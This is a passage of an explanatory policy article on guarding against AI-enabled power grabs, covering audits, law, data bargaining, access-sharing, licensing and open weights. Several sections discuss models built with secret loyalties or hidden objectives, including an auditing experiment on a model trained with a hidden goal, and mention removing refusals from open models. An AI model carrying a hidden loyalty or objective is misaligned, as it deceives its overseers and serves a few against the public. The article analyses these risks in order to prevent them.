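The dispute also showed that contractual restrictions on military AI are hard to enforce. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, or change or switch off a model after delivering it. The Pentagon could therefore have broken the contract's two restrictions without the company knowing. Training a model to refuse works even when the developer can't see how it is used. But the majority in Washington cited the restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude as support for the Pentagon's fears. If that reasoning stands, a developer that trains military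 AI to refuse a president's illegal order might risk the same label. The judges were discussing tasks that the Pentagon considers authorised, but a president planning a coup would also claim that his orders were authorised.

### Who can check what happens inside an AI company?

Employees of AI companies are the people best placed to build a secret loyalty into a model. Forethought recommends having independent auditors examine a model's internal workings, its training data and the code that produced it. It also recommends dividing development among several teams and recording a digital fingerprint of the finished model so that later tampering can be detected. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* also recommends closely monitoring "helpful-only" models, which have no safeguards and follow any instruction. These measures slow research and give more people a chance to leak secrets.

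An experiment suggests that auditors need deep access to a model. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded. The fourth could use the model but not see its internals or training data. A company head with better AI than the auditors might hide a loyalty in a model more skilfully than these researchers hid the objective.

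On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that calls for each company to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, so no court can enforce it.

California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety plan, report serious incidents and send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. It also protects whistleblowers, but it doesn't require an outside audit. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar. California's definition of catastrophic risk covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and AI that escapes control, and excludes lawful activity by the federal government. A company could therefore obey the law without checking whether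 its models were secretly loyal to its chief executive.

### How can the law protect people's records and faces?

One official can do less damage if no single register controls everything and nobody can change a person's record without telling that person. Estonia keeps its agencies' databases separate and passes individual records between them through a logged network. Many of these agencies let residents see online when the agency has looked at their data.

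The United States has had a version of notice and appeal since 1988. Before cutting someone's benefits because of something it found by comparing databases, an agency generally has to check the finding, tell the person and give them time to reply. But the law exempts some police and security work and protects only citizens and permanent residents, so it would have been little help to many of the living immigrants on the Social Security death list. Policy has since moved towards joining databases, and in March 2025 Trump ordered agencies to remove barriers to sharing unclassified data, with the aim of finding fraud and waste.

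Separate databases make fraud harder to detect, and advance notice can give criminals time to move their money. A law could address these problems by letting officials act immediately in an emergency, as long as any change they made expired within days unless a judge approved it.

The European Union's AI Act bans some uses of AI. Since February 2025, governments and companies may not score people on their behaviour or character over time if the score leads to disproportionate treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated setting. The Act also forbids anyone to infer a person's politics or religion from biometric data, or to build face-recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or security cameras. Police may use live face recognition in public only for listed purposes, such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack, and normally need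 permission from a judge or an independent authority.

These limits are stronger than any company's promise because they apply whichever supplier a government uses. But the Act does not cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so an EU government in a dispute like the one over Claude could probably ignore it.

### Can people bargain over their data?

AI companies need text, pictures and research that other people produce. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) explains why the producers get so little for it. Information costs almost nothing to copy, so competition pushes its price towards zero, and most of its value goes to whoever can gather and process it on a large scale.

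One proposal is for journalists, scientists, artists and ordinary users to pool their data and let a trusted organisation negotiate for them. The organisation could ask for money, as well as reports on how a company uses the data or a ban on certain uses. This would give people some say over AI even if nobody needed their labour, whereas small shareholders in an AI company would have very little.

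Producers who sell their data as a group would have to stop companies from taking it without permission. Governments would have to change or clarify competition law, which may treat independent producers who agree on a price as a cartel. The group would also need to be large, because if a tenth of the world's photographers sold separately, a company might get all the pictures it needed from them. The company would also keep any data it had already collected.

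People can still get results by acting together. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a class action over pirated books, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works. Few of the authors could have sued alone. But the settlement paid for past copying and gave them no continuing say in what Anthropic does with its models.

### Should powerful AI be shared or restricted?

Giving more people access to powerful AI makes it harder for a few to dominate the rest, but also gives access to more potential attackers. For illustration, suppose each organisation with a dangerous AI system has a 1% chance of letting someone use it for an attack. If one of these organisations tries to seize power, each of the others has a 50% chance of stopping it. All these chances are independent.

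| Organisations with access | Chance of at least one attack | Chance that nobody stops a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 100% |
| 5 | 5% | 6% |
| 10 | 10% | 0.2% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | Almost 0% |

When organisations share access to a dangerous AI system, the first few provide most of the protection against a takeover, but the risk of an attack keeps growing as more are added. This favours sharing the most dangerous systems among a small number of independent organisations. In practice they might not be independent, since one government could put pressure on all of them.

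Forethought recommends different rules for who controls and uses AI, depending on what the AI can do. It says several government bodies should oversee AI that designs weapons, and that this AI should not be widely shared. AI that finds software flaws should go first to the people who protect important systems. Employees and auditors should have access to AI that does AI research, so that nobody can use it alone to build a hidden loyalty into an AI system. Forethought would give the public AI for planning and general office work wherever possible, because it expects wide access to do more good than harm.

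Under this compromise, a citizen would still have to rely on an auditor or an opposition party to use the restricted systems on her behalf.

### What would a pause, a licence or a national project do?

If every leading developer stopped training stronger models, the leader could not pull further ahead, and courts and legislatures would have time to respond, but if only one company stopped, its rivals would gain. A pause that covered only public releases could be worse for individuals, because companies could keep using new models internally while everyone else waited. Whoever verified a pause and decided when it ended would also have power over the whole industry. Nadella had this in mind when he said that a handful of entities should not control the mechanism.

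Licensing would move power to the government, and often to large companies. If a licence cost $20 million a year, a company with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.1% of it on the licence, while a start-up with revenue of $20 million would spend all of it. A government could also refuse a licence to a critic. During its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic could still sell Claude to most of its customers. If the government had been able to revoke a licence to develop AI, it could have shut the company down. A licensing law would therefore need published criteria and a court hearing before the government could withdraw a licence.

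A single national project would concentrate power most. It could reduce racing between companies, spend more on safety and make it harder for foreign spies to steal models. But no rival would have AI good enough to check the project's systems for secret loyalties, and without competitors the project would have less reason to share its best models. Forethought advises against such a project unless other risks make it necessary. If they do, it recommends that courts, legislators and ideally allied countries oversee the project, and that several organisations sell access to its models.

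### Should developers publish their models' weights?

Open-weight release protects people against being cut off because, unlike the other safeguards, it gives them a tool that the powerful cannot take back. Once a model's weights are public, its developer can't raise the price, read users' conversations or close a critic's account, and no government can order the developer to do so. Outsiders can also study the model for hidden behaviour.

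The strongest objection to open release is that it defeats several other safeguards. Anyone can remove a published model's refusals and nobody can recall the model, so a rule against helping with coups would not stop a general who downloaded it. Developers also could no longer ban dangerous users or give defenders a head start.

Open models may also spread power less than their supporters hope. Vincent and colleagues point out that open models may not be enough if the best closed models stay ahead, or if people need capital to profit from open ones.

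The case for release is therefore good when society can absorb the likely misuse, as it can with most writing, legal and office work, but weak for a model that would make mass killing much easier. For models in between, a developer could delay release while defenders prepare, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. A delay without a deadline can easily become permanent, so the law could require anyone who wants to extend a delay to demonstrate a specific danger to an independent body. That body would need its own experts, because companies that sell closed models and security services that want to keep an advantage both have reasons to exaggerate the risk.
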